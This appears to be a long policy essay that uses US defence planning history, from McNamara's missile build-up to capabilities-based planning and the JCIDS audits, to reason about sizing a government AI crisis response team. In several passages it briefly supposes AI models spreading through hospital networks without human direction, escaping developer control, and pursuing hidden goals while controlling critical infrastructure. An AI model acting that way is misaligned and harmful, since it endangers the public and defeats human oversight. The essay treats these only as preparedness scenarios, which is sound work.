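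McNamara admitted in the same speech that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. He still defended the original decision, because he did not have that information in 1961. Buying insurance is not a mistake just because the house does not burn down, so this is a fair defence of planning on a worst credible forecast, though it does not excuse doubling the requirement afterwards.

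By 1965 Robert McNamara's Defense Department was planning against two Soviet forces, one that intelligence expected and one that was "higher than expected". In the most extreme version of the second, 200 Soviet missiles would each carry up to 15 accurate, separately aimed warheads by 1972, and thousands of interceptors would protect Soviet cities. The United States was developing such warheads but had no evidence that the Soviet Union was. McNamara's staff assumed the Soviet programme had started on the same date as their own. *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* calls this "an extremely high and very unlikely threat", but McNamara used it to set the timetable for Poseidon, a new submarine missile that would cost about $1.1 billion to develop.

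McNamara did not buy everything the threat could have justified. The armed services proposed spending $50.5 billion on these forces over five years, and he recommended $27.3 billion. In several cases, he funded a weapon's development but postponed the decision to produce it. Enthoven told American Heritage that McNamara had also approved a spare Minuteman factory, which his staff expected never to use. The factory would save time if the Soviet force grew faster than expected, and it cost much less than building the missiles. However, Enthoven remembered the main plan as being based on the most probable threats, which is hard to reconcile with McNamara's explanation of the 1,000 missiles.

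The forecasts then became too low. In 1965 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 500 to 800 ICBM launchers by mid-1970. A later memorandum, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, raised the forecast for 1968 from 514–582 to 600–700 because the Soviet Union had started deploying one type of missile faster. By the end of 1970 the Soviet Union had more than 1,200 launchers, exceeding the American force of 1,054. Even the 1965 memorandum's scenario of a large Soviet response to American missile defences had assumed only 1,040 by that year. A planner who had learned from the missile gap to trust the most likely estimate would have underestimated the Soviet force.

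In the late 1970s, some American strategists warned of another worst case, a "window of vulnerability" in the early and mid-1980s when Soviet missiles would be able to destroy American missiles in their silos before new American ones were ready. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) objects that even if the Soviet Union had gained this capability, it might not have been able to exploit it, because the outcome of an attack would have been highly uncertain and the United States had other nuclear forces with which to retaliate. In a worst credible forecast, every step from capability to harm needs to be credible. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software is still several steps away from shutting down the hospital.

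### How one side's precautions become the other's threat

The Soviet build-up of the late 1960s may have been partly a response to American worst-case planning. McNamara thought so, and told the National Security Archive that the excess of Western weapons had eventually "stimulated" the Soviet Union to build many more.

American planners estimated what Soviet factories could build in seven years and ordered enough missiles to cope with it. Soviet planners could see the American missiles and had to allow for what American factories might build next. If they ordered more missiles in response, the Americans had to raise their estimate. This could continue even if neither government wanted a war. In the 1967 speech, as excerpted by Arms Control Wonk, McNamara called this the "action-reaction phenomenon" and said that even "realistically potential actions" were enough to cause a reaction.

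In his 1965 memorandum, he estimated that without missile defences, a Soviet first strike in 1975 would kill 130 to 135 million Americans. Defending 47 cities and taking related measures would cost $35.7 billion and reduce deaths to between 50 and 80 million. But if the Soviet Union responded with more missiles and its own defences, deaths would rise again to between 75 and 100 million. The total American bill, including the forces needed for retaliation, would rise from $52.5 billion to $60.8 billion. The defences would then save fewer lives at a higher cost.

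In June 1967, the Soviet Union was building missile defences around Moscow. McNamara told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the United States would respond with more offensive missiles. Kosygin went red in the face, pounded the table and replied, "Defense is moral; offense is immoral!", according to McNamara's account to WGBH.

Three months later, McNamara warned publicly that a heavy American defence would lead the Soviet Union to "cancel out our defensive advantage" (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). He then announced a lighter system against China, which would cost $5 billion, compared with about $40 billion for the heavy one (Gwertzman, *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*, 1967). Senator William Fulbright predicted that the thin system would "be thick before long".

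Having far more weapons than an opponent can be dangerous in a crisis too. The United States had 20 warheads for every Soviet one, and Soviet missiles were unprotected, so Soviet leaders who feared an attack had a reason to fire first. When a journalist told McNamara that the Soviet Union was starting to protect its missile sites, he said "thank God," and a senator demanded his resignation for the remark.

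MIRVs are perhaps the clearest example of a precaution becoming a threat. In 1965, American planners worried about Soviet MIRVs for which they had no evidence. The United States deployed its own on Minuteman missiles in 1970, so Soviet planners faced a real version of the threat the Americans had imagined. The Soviet Union deployed MIRVs in the mid-1970s.

Not everyone accepted this explanation of the arms race. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter called the theory a "portentous tautology" in 1974 and thought the United States was not competing hard enough. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary who supported arms control, observed that the Soviet Union kept building up whether the United States did the same or slowed down. Krepon himself thought the two countries always competed, though not always in step. If Brown was right, American restraint would have achieved little. The Soviet Union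 did have its own reasons to expand after 1962, when it backed down over Cuba with a much smaller arsenal than the United States had.

For AI, the risk depends on the kind of preparation. A response team that one country's hospitals can call for help does not make foreign governments less safe. But a government that assumed the worst about a rival's AI programme, and rushed to build more powerful systems first, could well make its own forecast come true. Publishing an early forecast may also speed up development, because optimistic forecasts of AI attract money and talent, as Sarma and colleagues point out.

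### Whether the extra weapons were worth it

Defenders of McNamara's policy can reply that deterrence held, since the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war. McNamara counted three times in his seven years in office when the two countries came very close to war, over Berlin in 1961, Cuba in 1962 and the Middle East in 1967. If a smaller American force had tempted Soviet leaders to take one more risk in any of these crises, the money saved would have been trivial compared with the damage.

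Cuba also shows how dangerous it can be to rely on the most likely estimate. The CIA reported during the crisis that there were no nuclear warheads on the island. McNamara later learned that there had been about 162, including short-range weapons that Soviet troops could have used against an invasion. He told the National Security Archive that most of Kennedy's advisers would have recommended attacking within a day or so if Khrushchev had not announced that he was withdrawing the missiles. An adviser who planned for the worst credible case would have assumed the warheads were there, and would have had a much stronger reason to oppose an invasion.

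The absence of a nuclear war does not show that 1,000 Minutemen were necessary. Kaysen's 400 might have deterred the Soviet Union just as well and led it to build fewer missiles. Or Soviet leaders might have built just as many and pushed harder over Berlin. Nobody can test this, because there was no second Cold War in which the United States bought fewer missiles. The peaceful outcome also does not show that the risk was low. McNamara recalled an American bomber crash that bypassed several of the safeguards on the plane's nuclear bomb, and a larger arsenal creates more chances for such accidents.

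AI companies will have similar trouble judging their own precautions. If nobody ever makes a biological weapon with Claude's help, Anthropic's filters may have prevented one, or there may have been no one capable of making one. The company can at least count the requests it blocks, but it can't easily tell which came from people who would have tried to make a weapon.

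## The case for planning across a range of futures

Ministers could also plan for a range of futures instead of relying on a single forecast. They would list the ways AI might develop, work out what the response team would need to do in each, and pay first for the skills and powers that would be useful in many of them. The US Department of Defense announced a similar change in 2001, after almost forty years of planning against one or two enemies, but it never fully adopted the new approach.

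### The bounding threat

In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), the RAND analyst Paul K. Davis traces the older method to McNamara's years as defence secretary. Planners picked a bounding threat, an enemy so demanding that forces able to defeat it should also handle any lesser one. They then wrote one or two point scenarios, each a fully specified war, and bought what those wars required. Davis calls this "a trick, a shortcut that served reasonably well for many years". It worked because the Soviet Union could threaten the United States on land, at sea, in the air and in space, all over the world, so a force built to fight it had some of nearly every kind of capability.

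After the Soviet collapse there was no enemy that large. In 1990 General Colin Powell suggested planning for a war in the east and a war in the west. Les Aspin, President Clinton's first defence secretary, thought this too abstract, and in 1993 he substituted two regional wars, which planners took to be an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and a North Korean invasion of South Korea. Aspin's review included cautions about how to use the two wars, but planners treated them as a new bounding threat anyway, and specified the enemy's units, the days of warning and the dates on which American troops would deploy.

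Neither of the wars in the planning scenarios happened as written. CSIS's *Bad Idea* (2017), a commentary from a Washington think tank, notes that the United States invaded Iraq, whereas the scenario had Iraq as the invader, and that North Korea has not invaded the South. American forces meanwhile spent years fighting insurgents, which neither scenario had prepared them to do.

The US Department of Defense made the change official in its *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001), which Donald Rumsfeld's staff had largely finished before the attacks of 11 September and published at the end of that month. They wanted to move from a "threat-based" model to a "capabilities-based" one, which would consider how an enemy might fight more than who the enemy was or where the war would be. Planners would build a mix of forces that was "robust across the spectrum of possible force requirements" instead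 of optimising for two regions. The department still planned to be able to fight two wars at overlapping times, and it added the defence of American territory and a number of smaller operations.

### What the labels get wrong

GAO, Congress's auditor, also called the old model "threat-based," and both labels stuck. They are easy to misread as saying that the Pentagon moved in 2001 from preparing for the most likely case, the enemy it expected (threat-based planning), to preparing for the worst case, everything an enemy could possibly do (capabilities-based planning).

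Davis's account does not support this. Planners in the 1990s were preparing for neither the most likely war nor the worst one. They assumed larger Iraqi and North Korean armies than seemed likely to exist, but a large army takes time to assemble, and its preparations would have warned the United States. The scenarios also assumed that American forces would have well-stocked bases nearby. A smaller attack without warning, by an enemy who threatened any neighbour that lent the Americans a base, might have been harder to stop. Davis finds it ironic that people accused the Defense Department of worst-case planning when its scenarios made "very optimistic assumptions" about much of what its forces would need.

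Capabilities-based planning works within a budget, so it is not worst-case planning. Davis defines it as planning under uncertainty for response capabilities that suit a wide range of challenges and circumstances, "while working within an economic framework". He adds that nobody seriously proposes spending nearly $400 billion a year to insure against the abstract possibility that some threat might arise somewhere. He instead distinguishes planning that depends on one or a very few point scenarios from planning that examines many. CSIS agrees that the two approaches differ in the range of threats that planners examine, and attributes some of the confusion to an "extraordinarily poor description" in the 2001 review.

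How many futures a plan covers is therefore a separate choice from how severe they are. The UK's influenza plan covered a single, severe future. Planning for a bounding threat works only if dangers differ mainly in size, so that whoever can handle the largest can handle the rest. Sarma and colleagues come close to assuming this about AI when they write that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that serve well in easier ones. That is probably true of emergency contacts and secure telephones. But a response team designed for a model attacking hospitals, banks and power stations at once would be made up largely of network engineers, and might include no one who could tell whether a novice's pathogen would work.

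### From a list of worries to a set of tests

Davis starts with a list of fifteen plausible worries, including a North Korean invasion, a Russian threat to the Baltic states, and American attacks on drug lords in Latin America. Each is only a name at this stage, and he admits that the list is not much use to an analyst except for broadening the imagination.

Planners then map the circumstances in which each worry could come true. Davis sorts these into six groups: the political context, including allies and warning; each side's aims and strategy; the size of the forces; how well they fight; terrain and weather; and whatever else the analyst's model assumes. He thinks these details often matter more than the worry's name. Similarly, a helicopter designer thinks about deserts because they remind her that dust wears away rotor blades, even though she isn't designing for one particular flight.

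The scenario "a model breaks into hospital networks" can describe situations that differ greatly in difficulty. The response team would have a fairly easy job if the model ran on one company's computers and the company wanted help. If criminals had copied it onto rented machines in several countries, the same team might achieve very little until someone found the legal authority to disconnect the machines.

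The next step is to decide what counts as success. Davis wants planners to measure missions rather than equipment. For stopping an invading army, he measures how far the army gets, with an illustrative goal of 100 km, which is consistent with the depth of Kuwait. A ministry could measure the hours between a hospital's first alert and someone cutting the model off, which would be much more informative than counting the specialists it had hired.

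Planners can now test their options across the full range of circumstances. In Davis's invasion example, aircraft and missiles must stop an army by themselves. The outcome depends on how fast the army moves, how many vehicles it can lose before it halts, how long its air defences keep aircraft away, how many aircraft are there at the start, and how many vehicles each one destroys per day. About 100 aircraft destroying four vehicles a day each can meet the goal of halting the army within 100 km, but only if it moves at 35 km a day, halts after losing 1,000 vehicles, and loses its air defences within a day.

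If the air defences last five days, an army moving 35 km a day will have travelled 175 km before the first attack, and no number of extra aircraft can make up for that. At 70 km a day, it would pass the 100 km line during the second day. The department might do better to buy ways of evading the air defences or slowing the army. A point scenario that fixed the speed and the delay in advance would have hidden this.

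A full test can involve thousands or even millions of cases, so Davis uses simple models that run on a personal computer. He checks them against detailed simulations, war games and real operations. He wants the results to show where an option works and where it fails, instead of giving it one overall score. For example, he judges a proposed rapid strike force mainly by how many more situations it could handle, rather than by how much better it would do in the standard war.

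Armies know roughly how fast tanks move, but AI planners have no comparable figure for how fast a model would spread through hospital networks with nobody directing it. A test of the response team would therefore have to rely much more on exercises and judgement.

### Choosing within a budget

Davis does not believe there is a rigorous way to divide money between very different purposes. He offers a scorecard to organise the argument, and fills it with invented numbers. It has four columns: two classes of war, weighted a third and a sixth, and the management of the forces and the effect on allies and possible enemies, weighted a quarter each. The existing force scores 5 out of 10 in every column. A package of small smart bombs scores 7, 5, 5 and 7, or about 6.2 overall, and costs $0.05 billion. A large package of communications and surveillance electronics scores 7.0 overall and costs $2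 billion.

| Purchase | Overall score | Cost ($ billion) | Score divided by cost | Gain over 5 divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small smart bombs | 6.2 | 0.05 | 123 | 23 |
| Standing joint headquarters | 6.8 | 0.25 | 27 | 7.0 |
| Support for independent brigades | 7.1 | 0.30 | 24 | 6.9 |
| Extra squadron of F-22 fighters | 6.2 | 0.60 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Smaller electronics package | 6.4 | 1.00 | 6 | 1.4 |
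| Larger electronics package | 7.0 | 2.00 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

Davis divides the whole score by the cost, as in the fourth column. This makes cheap purchases look better than they are, because the existing force already scores 5 without new spending. A $10 million purchase that achieved nothing would have a ratio of 500, four times that of the bombs. Davis writes that a purchase that achieves nothing has a ratio of zero, but that is true only if the ratio uses the gain over the existing force instead of the whole score.

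The last column does so, using unrounded scores. The order stays the same, but the bombs' lead over the larger electronics package shrinks from about 35 to 1 to about 23 to 1, and the headquarters and the brigades become nearly equal. The three cheapest purchases together cost $0.6 billion, the same as the F-22 squadron, which has the same scores as the bombs alone.

Because people will disagree about the weights, Davis suggests running the scorecard from about three points of view that serious officials hold. One official might care most about being ready for war now, while another would accept fewer weapons in return for better ones later. If a purchase ranks highly from every point of view, not funding it becomes "embarrassing", even for people who prefer other purchases.

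The bombs pass this test easily. They help in only two of the four columns, but they have the highest gain per dollar as long as those two columns together have at least a quarter of the weight. The brigades are the only purchase that improves every column, which makes them attractive to an official who has no idea how to weight the columns.

Davis also warns against using the probabilities of different wars to decide how much to buy. Some wars are unlikely because the United States is ready for them, and they could become more likely if it stopped preparing. This applies to only part of the AI problem, because preparation may deter attacks but can't deter accidents. Criminals, for example, might stop attacking hospitals if a good response team kept defeating them.

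### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, also at RAND, developed a related method in the early 2000s called robust decision making. They meant it for deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. Analysts start with a plan, run it through many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, improve it and repeat. In an ordinary analysis, they would predict the future first and then look for the best plan. The aim is a plan that does acceptably in most futures, even if some other plan would do better in any one of them. Mengesha and colleagues cite Dutch flood protection and bank supervision as fields shaped by this way of thinking.

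Suppose the response team's plan is to telephone the developer and ask it to shut the dangerous model down. That fails if someone has stolen a copy, because the developer doesn't control it. Ministers could add a power to make cloud companies disconnect a customer who is running the copy. The analysts would test the plan again and find that it fails when the machines are abroad, so they would suggest agreements with other governments. Ministers would not have to estimate how likely a theft was to find these gaps, but they would still have to decide whether the gaps were worth closing.

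In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues built a version of this for AI crises. They collected 28 scenarios (one of their charts shows 29) in four classes: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid collecting whatever came to mind, they divided each class by three either-or questions, which give eight combinations per class. For cyberattacks, they asked whether someone intended the harm, whether access to the AI was concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acted without human approval.

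They then listed 65 response capabilities, each consisting of an action and its target, such as containing a deployed model. A rater takes one response capability and one scenario and answers three yes-or-no questions, which Mengesha and colleagues call gates:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
- Is it necessary, in the sense that nothing else could realistically take its place?

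The rater also scores effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. Effectiveness ranges from making no difference to changing the course of the crisis. Side effects range from money and effort alone to severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were never in much danger. Each scenario also has a severity from 1 to 3, where 3 means a threat to humanity's existence.

A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings, depending on what it wants. Mengesha and colleagues tried five.

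| Rule | A response capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly, at a cost of only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | meets the load-bearing test in a scenario of the highest severity |

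They ranked the response capabilities by the share of scenarios in which each one counted. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came out ahead under nearly every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions scored 0.04 (1 scenario in 28) and containing a deployed model scored 0.32 (9 in 28). Coordination helps in most crises but hardly ever ends one, and containment is more likely to be what stops the harm, even though it is useful less often.

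Mengesha and colleagues tentatively suggest that a government could start preparing before it has agreed on how much risk to accept. The rules overlap, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Anything that counts under decisive-only or do-no-harm also counts under no-regret, and anything that counts under worst-case also counts under load-bearing. The rule that produced a different result is the only one that requires a major effect, which is presumably what ministers paying for a response team hope for.

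The evidence is also very thin. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 response capabilities, did the rating themselves, and rated each one at most twice. A full set would need ratings for 1,820 pairs, preferably from several experts each. They ran out of time, and they say their particular ranking is tentative. Many of the ratings are informed guesses about things no government has ever tried. They also didn't estimate what any capability would cost to build, so ministers can't use the results to divide a budget, which is the last step in Davis's method.

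The pilot's rankings are harder to use because, in some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 response capabilities were indispensable at the same time. If that finding is right, a government that bought only the three highest-scoring capabilities would still fail in those scenarios, because it would lack the other nine. Ranking items separately works much better for smart bombs and fighter squadrons, which are useful by themselves, than for the parts of an emergency response.

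In 62% of the loss-of-control pairs, the scenario called for something that a government could not improvise in time, compared with 36% for cyberattacks, where existing agencies can handle more of the response. Some of the gaps are easy to close. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead organisation for each type of crisis and checking which working relationships with AI companies and foreign regulators already exist. Ministers could do both long before the response team is ready.

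### Preparations that suit several timelines

Sarma and colleagues sort preparations by how much they depend on when powerful AI arrives. Some are worth having whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, or through a method quite unlike today's. Their examples are expert staff, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums where governments can coordinate. Other preparations make sense only if powerful AI is coming soon, such as strict near-term safety requirements, or only if it is not, such as waiting to see what happens to jobs. Officials who choose a policy that depends on timing should state their assumption openly and plan to review it.

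The same policy can have parts of both kinds. A government can wait for job losses before paying extra unemployment benefits, but the laws, budgets and retraining places that support those payments take years to arrange. Sarma and colleagues would put these in place early. They would also fund research and training steadily regardless of the forecasts, because stopping and restarting costs a lot.

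The response team's legal powers, its contacts with developers and a core of people who understand AI systems would also be useful on almost any timeline. The total number of staff and the tools for dealing with one generation of models depend much more on the timeline. Ministers could start with a small team and enlarge it later, but even the small team would need its own support, including lawyers and secure computers. Davis describes how armies save money by keeping support units at the level of the division, so when a single brigade deploys, it takes much of that support with it and can leave the rest of the division almost unusable. A response team that borrowed its lawyers and secure computers from the national cybersecurity agency could similarly leave that agency almost unable to function in the middle of a crisis.

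Sarma and colleagues did not test their sorting against a set of futures, but British officials now have a set that could be used for such a test. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures. They leave out any action by the UK government so that departments can see how their own policies would change each future.

| Scenario | AI capability by 2030 | Security |
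|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress has slowed, and AI beats humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Defences generally keep pace with attacks |
| Open Frontier | The same as in Slow Burn | Attacks generally outpace defences, and open models help the attackers |
| Augmented Growth | AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Shared international standards prevent most severe misuse |
| Transformation Economy | The same as in Augmented Growth | Systems are generally safe, but many office workers lose their jobs |
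| Take-Off | AI beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Systems with hidden goals control critical infrastructure |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier are the most useful pair of scenarios for planning a response team. AI capability is at the bottom of the officials' five-point scale in both, but the team would be far busier in Open Frontier. Ministers could not tell which of the two to expect even if they had a perfect forecast of AI capability. The team would still have some work in Slow Burn, where AI-enabled cyberattacks are common, although an ordinary cybersecurity agency might cope with most of it. In Take-Off, a team of a few dozen specialists might make very little difference.

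### The weights hidden in a list

The Government Office for Science declined to estimate how likely its scenarios are, but a department that gives all five the same attention is treating Take-Off as if it had a one in five chance. If officials had written a second take-off scenario, the share would have risen to one in three without any new evidence about AI. Officials can also change the list for reasons unrelated to probability, as they did in 2026 when they added Augmented Growth partly to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

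The way the officials chose their scenarios does not solve this. For the original set, in 2023, they took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. A diverse set is good for finding weaknesses in a policy but a poor basis for counting how often the policy succeeds, because a strange and unlikely future adds more diversity than a second version of an ordinary one.

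Mengesha and colleagues accept that, without explicit weights, the choice of scenarios determines how much each kind of emergency counts. They cite an American list of national emergency capabilities that favoured terrorism over other emergencies because twelve of the fifteen scenarios behind it concerned terrorism. Their own collection is also skewed. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of answers, they kept a more severe one, and they admit that most of the collection is closer to Take-Off than to Slow Burn. Seven of the 28 scenarios threaten humanity's existence, so counting each scenario equally gives such crises a quarter of the total weight. Few forecasters would put the chance that high. A ranking that looks robust across all futures may therefore partly reflect the worst cases.

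Explicit probabilities would correct the bias, but they would also require the forecasts that the method was meant to avoid. Mengesha and colleagues prefer to publish the questions they used to divide the scenarios, so that others can see the bias and dispute it. That is better than hiding the bias, but a future that nobody thought to include still gets a weight of zero, as a coronavirus pandemic did in the UK's 2019 assessment.

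A stronger reply is to check whether the weights change the decision. Suppose ministers conclude that the response team would be worth having only in Open Frontier and Take-Off. If they simply counted futures, they would reject the team by three to two. But if the team would prevent damage worth ten times its cost in either of those two futures, and none in the others, it is worth building as long as the two together have more than a 10% chance. An adviser who puts that chance at 15% and one who puts it at 60% should therefore both support the team, even though they disagree a great deal about AI.

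If one of them says 5% instead, the disagreement matters again. Ministers would have to decide whose probability to believe, or use a rule that doesn't need probabilities, such as minimising the worst possible loss or regret.

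## What capabilities-based planning delivered in defence

In 2003 the US Department of Defense created the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) to turn capabilities-based planning into decisions about what to buy. Auditors, officers and outside analysts wrote a great deal about the system, most of it critical, and in August 2025 the department ordered it abolished.

Before JCIDS, each armed service worked out its own needs, usually with a particular enemy in mind. The services often bought equipment that duplicated another service's or could not work with it in battle. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) quotes a 2002 memo in which Donald Rumsfeld complained that the existing process kept requiring "things that ought not to be required" while leaving out things that forces needed. His officials designed JCIDS to start from what American forces as a whole had to be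 able to do, and to put the most important needs first.

### The path of a proposal

The sponsor of a proposal, usually one of the services, began with a capabilities-based assessment. It listed the tasks that a mission required, checked which of them existing and planned forces could not do, and compared ways of filling the gap. Better training or a change in organisation might be enough, without new equipment. The sponsor then described the gap and its preferred solutions in an "initial capabilities document".

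A gatekeeper on the Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave the document to one of several review boards, each covering a field such as logistics or intelligence. Proposals that mattered to the whole force, including the most expensive ones, went on to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a group of the services' second-ranking officers led by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. If the council validated the gap, the sponsor studied the alternatives and submitted a second document, which named a particular system and specified how well it had to perform. The council had to approve that too before full development could start, and the sponsor wrote a third document before production.

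If the AI response team had gone through a process like this, the health department might have sponsored it. Its officials would have had to show that no existing agency could cut off a model attacking hospitals, compare a new team with a bigger cybersecurity agency, and then persuade a council of other departments that wanted money for their own projects.

In theory, this is close to Davis's method of testing options against many situations. The main difference is that Davis made planners choose within a budget, while the council approved needs and left funding to a separate process.

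### The 2008 audit

GAO looked at 90 initial proposals submitted between July 2003 and May 2008. Individual services sponsored 60 of them, and the combatant commands, which run American military operations, sponsored only 12. The commands had few analysts of their own, and their officials told GAO that they usually had to find a service with a similar need before anyone would act on theirs.

The reviews sometimes produced a joint solution. When the Navy proposed a landing system for its aircraft carriers, the board noticed that the Air Force needed something similar and covered both needs with one proposal. More often, each service pursued its own solution. The Army, for example, gave the Predator drone's manufacturer a separate contract to develop a similar drone called the Warrior. The department replied that many of the services' proposals addressed gaps that the commands had identified.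 GAO accepted that some did, but found that the services decided most of what the department pursued.

The council had validated 96% of the proposals that finished the process and rejected none outright. Of 203 initial and second-stage documents, it had validated 140, another 57 were still under review, and sponsors had let 6 lapse after reviewers returned them. Reviewers sent weak proposals back and sponsors improved them, so the high rate does not by itself show that the review was poor. But the council did not rank the proposals it approved, so its approval gave the people writing the budget very little help in deciding what to fund first.

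The council took an average of 319 days to validate an initial document and 242 days to validate a second-stage one. Those averages exclude documents still under review, which had already waited an average of 433 days at the initial stage and 476 days at the second, so the true averages were probably a good deal longer. Sponsors could also spend a year or more on the assessment before submitting anything. In total, two years or more could pass between noticing a need and getting it validated, which is as long as it would take to build the whole response team.

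Commanders could not always wait for the normal process. The Army went outside it to buy a $2 billion satellite communications system for troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, and in 2005 the Defense Department set up a separate, faster process for urgent needs in those wars.

### Whether JCIDS made the department overspend

According to GAO, the money needed to finish the department's major weapons programmes rose from about four times the money available each year in fiscal 2000 to almost six times in 2007. GAO's yearly figures give a different impression from these two endpoints, which make JCIDS seem to have made the problem much worse.

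| Fiscal year | Annual funding ($ billion) | Cost of finishing programmes ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 94 | 403 | 4.3 |
| 2001 | 104 | 338 | 3.3 |
| 2002 | 111 | 367 | 3.3 |
| 2003 | 137 | 716 | 5.2 |
| 2004 (JCIDS begins) | 148 | 780 | 5.3 |
| 2005 | 165 | 910 | 5.5 |
| 2006 | 157 | 998 | 6.4 |
| 2007 | 160 | 927 | 5.8 |

The remaining cost nearly doubled between 2002 and 2003, before the department had started using JCIDS in earnest. About three quarters of the ratio's rise from 2002 to 2007 came in that year, so JCIDS did not cause most of the overspending.

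Capabilities-based planning did not fix the problem either, though it was partly meant to. The number of major programmes grew from 77 to 93 after it began, and the ratio never returned to its 2003 level in the years GAO examined. Approved proposals also tended to gain supporters and budgets before anyone reviewed them again, so some of the damage from approving too many would have appeared only later.

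In its reply to GAO, the department denied that JCIDS was meant to be the main way of setting priorities. It said priorities were set in several places, including the budget process and the commands' annual lists of their most urgent needs. This is partly fair, since nobody can set priorities sensibly without knowing what things cost. But the department had created JCIDS to identify and rank needs, and if the ranking was happening elsewhere, it is unclear what sponsors gained from the two years they spent in the process.

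### The missing assessments

GAO's *Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* (2008) checked whether sponsors had done the analysis the system depended on. Of 19 proposals for drones, sensors and other ways of gathering intelligence, 12, including three of the most expensive, had no capabilities-based assessment.

Several sponsors had a reasonable excuse, because they had done other kinds of analysis before JCIDS existed. GAO did not assess the quality of that work. Other sponsors had already developed the system and wanted approval afterwards, or said they lacked time or clear instructions. Some thought had therefore gone into these 12 proposals, but the department could not know whether the sponsors had properly compared them with everything else it owned or was building.

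The seven completed assessments had similar omissions. Four lacked some or all of the required cost information. Only one documented that its sponsor had considered using national systems such as satellites. In one case, the Navy's analysts left out satellites partly because they did not have the security clearances to evaluate them. None explained whether and how the department could modify an existing system to fill the capability gap, although that might have been cheaper and quicker than building a new one.

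A dispute over Predator drones better illustrates what good analysis could add. US Central Command wanted more surveillance, and the Air Force and the command produced an analysis that supported buying more Predators. The under secretary for intelligence looked instead at how the military was using the ones it had. Each ground station could control only one Predator at a time, so surveillance lapsed while aircraft flew to and from the target. His office recommended more ground stations, or using other aircraft where Predators had too far to fly. A council of senior intelligence officials agreed, but the deputy secretary of defence kept the extra Predators in the budget. GAO objected that he had two analyses that addressed different questions and no agreed way to compare them, though it did not say his decision was wrong.

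### Why the department struggled

Part of the trouble was that people disagreed about what capabilities-based planning meant. Five years after adopting it, the department still had no official definition. Even the word "capability" was ambiguous. In the response team's case, it could mean the goal of getting a hospital back online, the task of cutting off the model, or the team that does the cutting. Officials tried to settle the matter in 2004 with a 24-word definition that included effects, tasks, means and ways.

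The department's review boards also had too few analysts. The Army and the Air Force told GAO they had several hundred staff working on their needs, while most of the boards had 12 or fewer. A single assessment could cost several million dollars and take several years of staff time. The boards therefore spent most of their time reading what the services sent them, and several admitted they could not really judge whether a proposal was feasible or what it would cost.

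Planning across a range of futures made this shortage worse. Analysts had to study more wars, and more versions of each, than in the 1990s. They also had to decide how to count equipment with several uses. A Predator drone can watch a road or fire a missile, so a planner comparing surveillance with strike forces has to decide how much of its cost belongs to each. There is no formula for dividing it, and the problem grows with every new mission planners consider.

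Finally, the reviewers had little reason to reject the services' requirements. Officers on the Joint Staff depended on their own services for promotion, and only the secretary of defence could overrule the services on their budgets. Mark Gunzinger, a former Pentagon official, said the services' vice chiefs had in effect agreed to support each other's requirements (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*). Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said of the council and its process, "They never met a military service requirement they didn't like" (quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform*).

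### The critics who wanted a real enemy

The audits measured paperwork, approval times and budgets. They could not establish whether American forces had become better prepared for a wide range of wars. Several critics thought the forces had become less prepared.

Some of these critics, who supported the ground forces, complained that the department was buying advanced weapons for imagined future wars while soldiers and marines fought insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. Ralph Peters, a columnist and retired Army officer, compared this to buying flood insurance while the house was on fire. By 2009 Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor, was again planning forces mainly around specific countries and existing dangers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009). Ministers who fund an AI response team could face the same complaint from hospitals that criminals are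 already attacking.

The magazine partly disagreed with Gates's critics of the old policy and recommended mixing the two approaches. Its main example was Dick Cheney's confirmation hearing as defence secretary in March 1989, where nobody mentioned Iraq. When Iraq invaded Kuwait the following year, Cheney had to fight with weapons his predecessors had started developing, including the F-117 stealth fighter.

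Colonel Michael Pietrucha argued more broadly in USNI News in 2015 that the department had stopped thinking about strategy because it was preparing to fight a list of weapons instead of a country with its own geography, allies and aims. A short-range stealth fighter, such as his example of the F-117, looks like a good purchase against a generic enemy with modern air defences. It would have suited a war in Europe in 1990, where NATO had plenty of protected airfields. In a war with China, he wrote, short-range fighters would have only one viable base, Okinawa, which Chinese missiles could destroy. Range and payload would matter much more than stealth.

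The F-117 therefore does not help much in choosing between the two approaches, because it suited both a war that planners had studied for decades and one that hardly anyone had expected.

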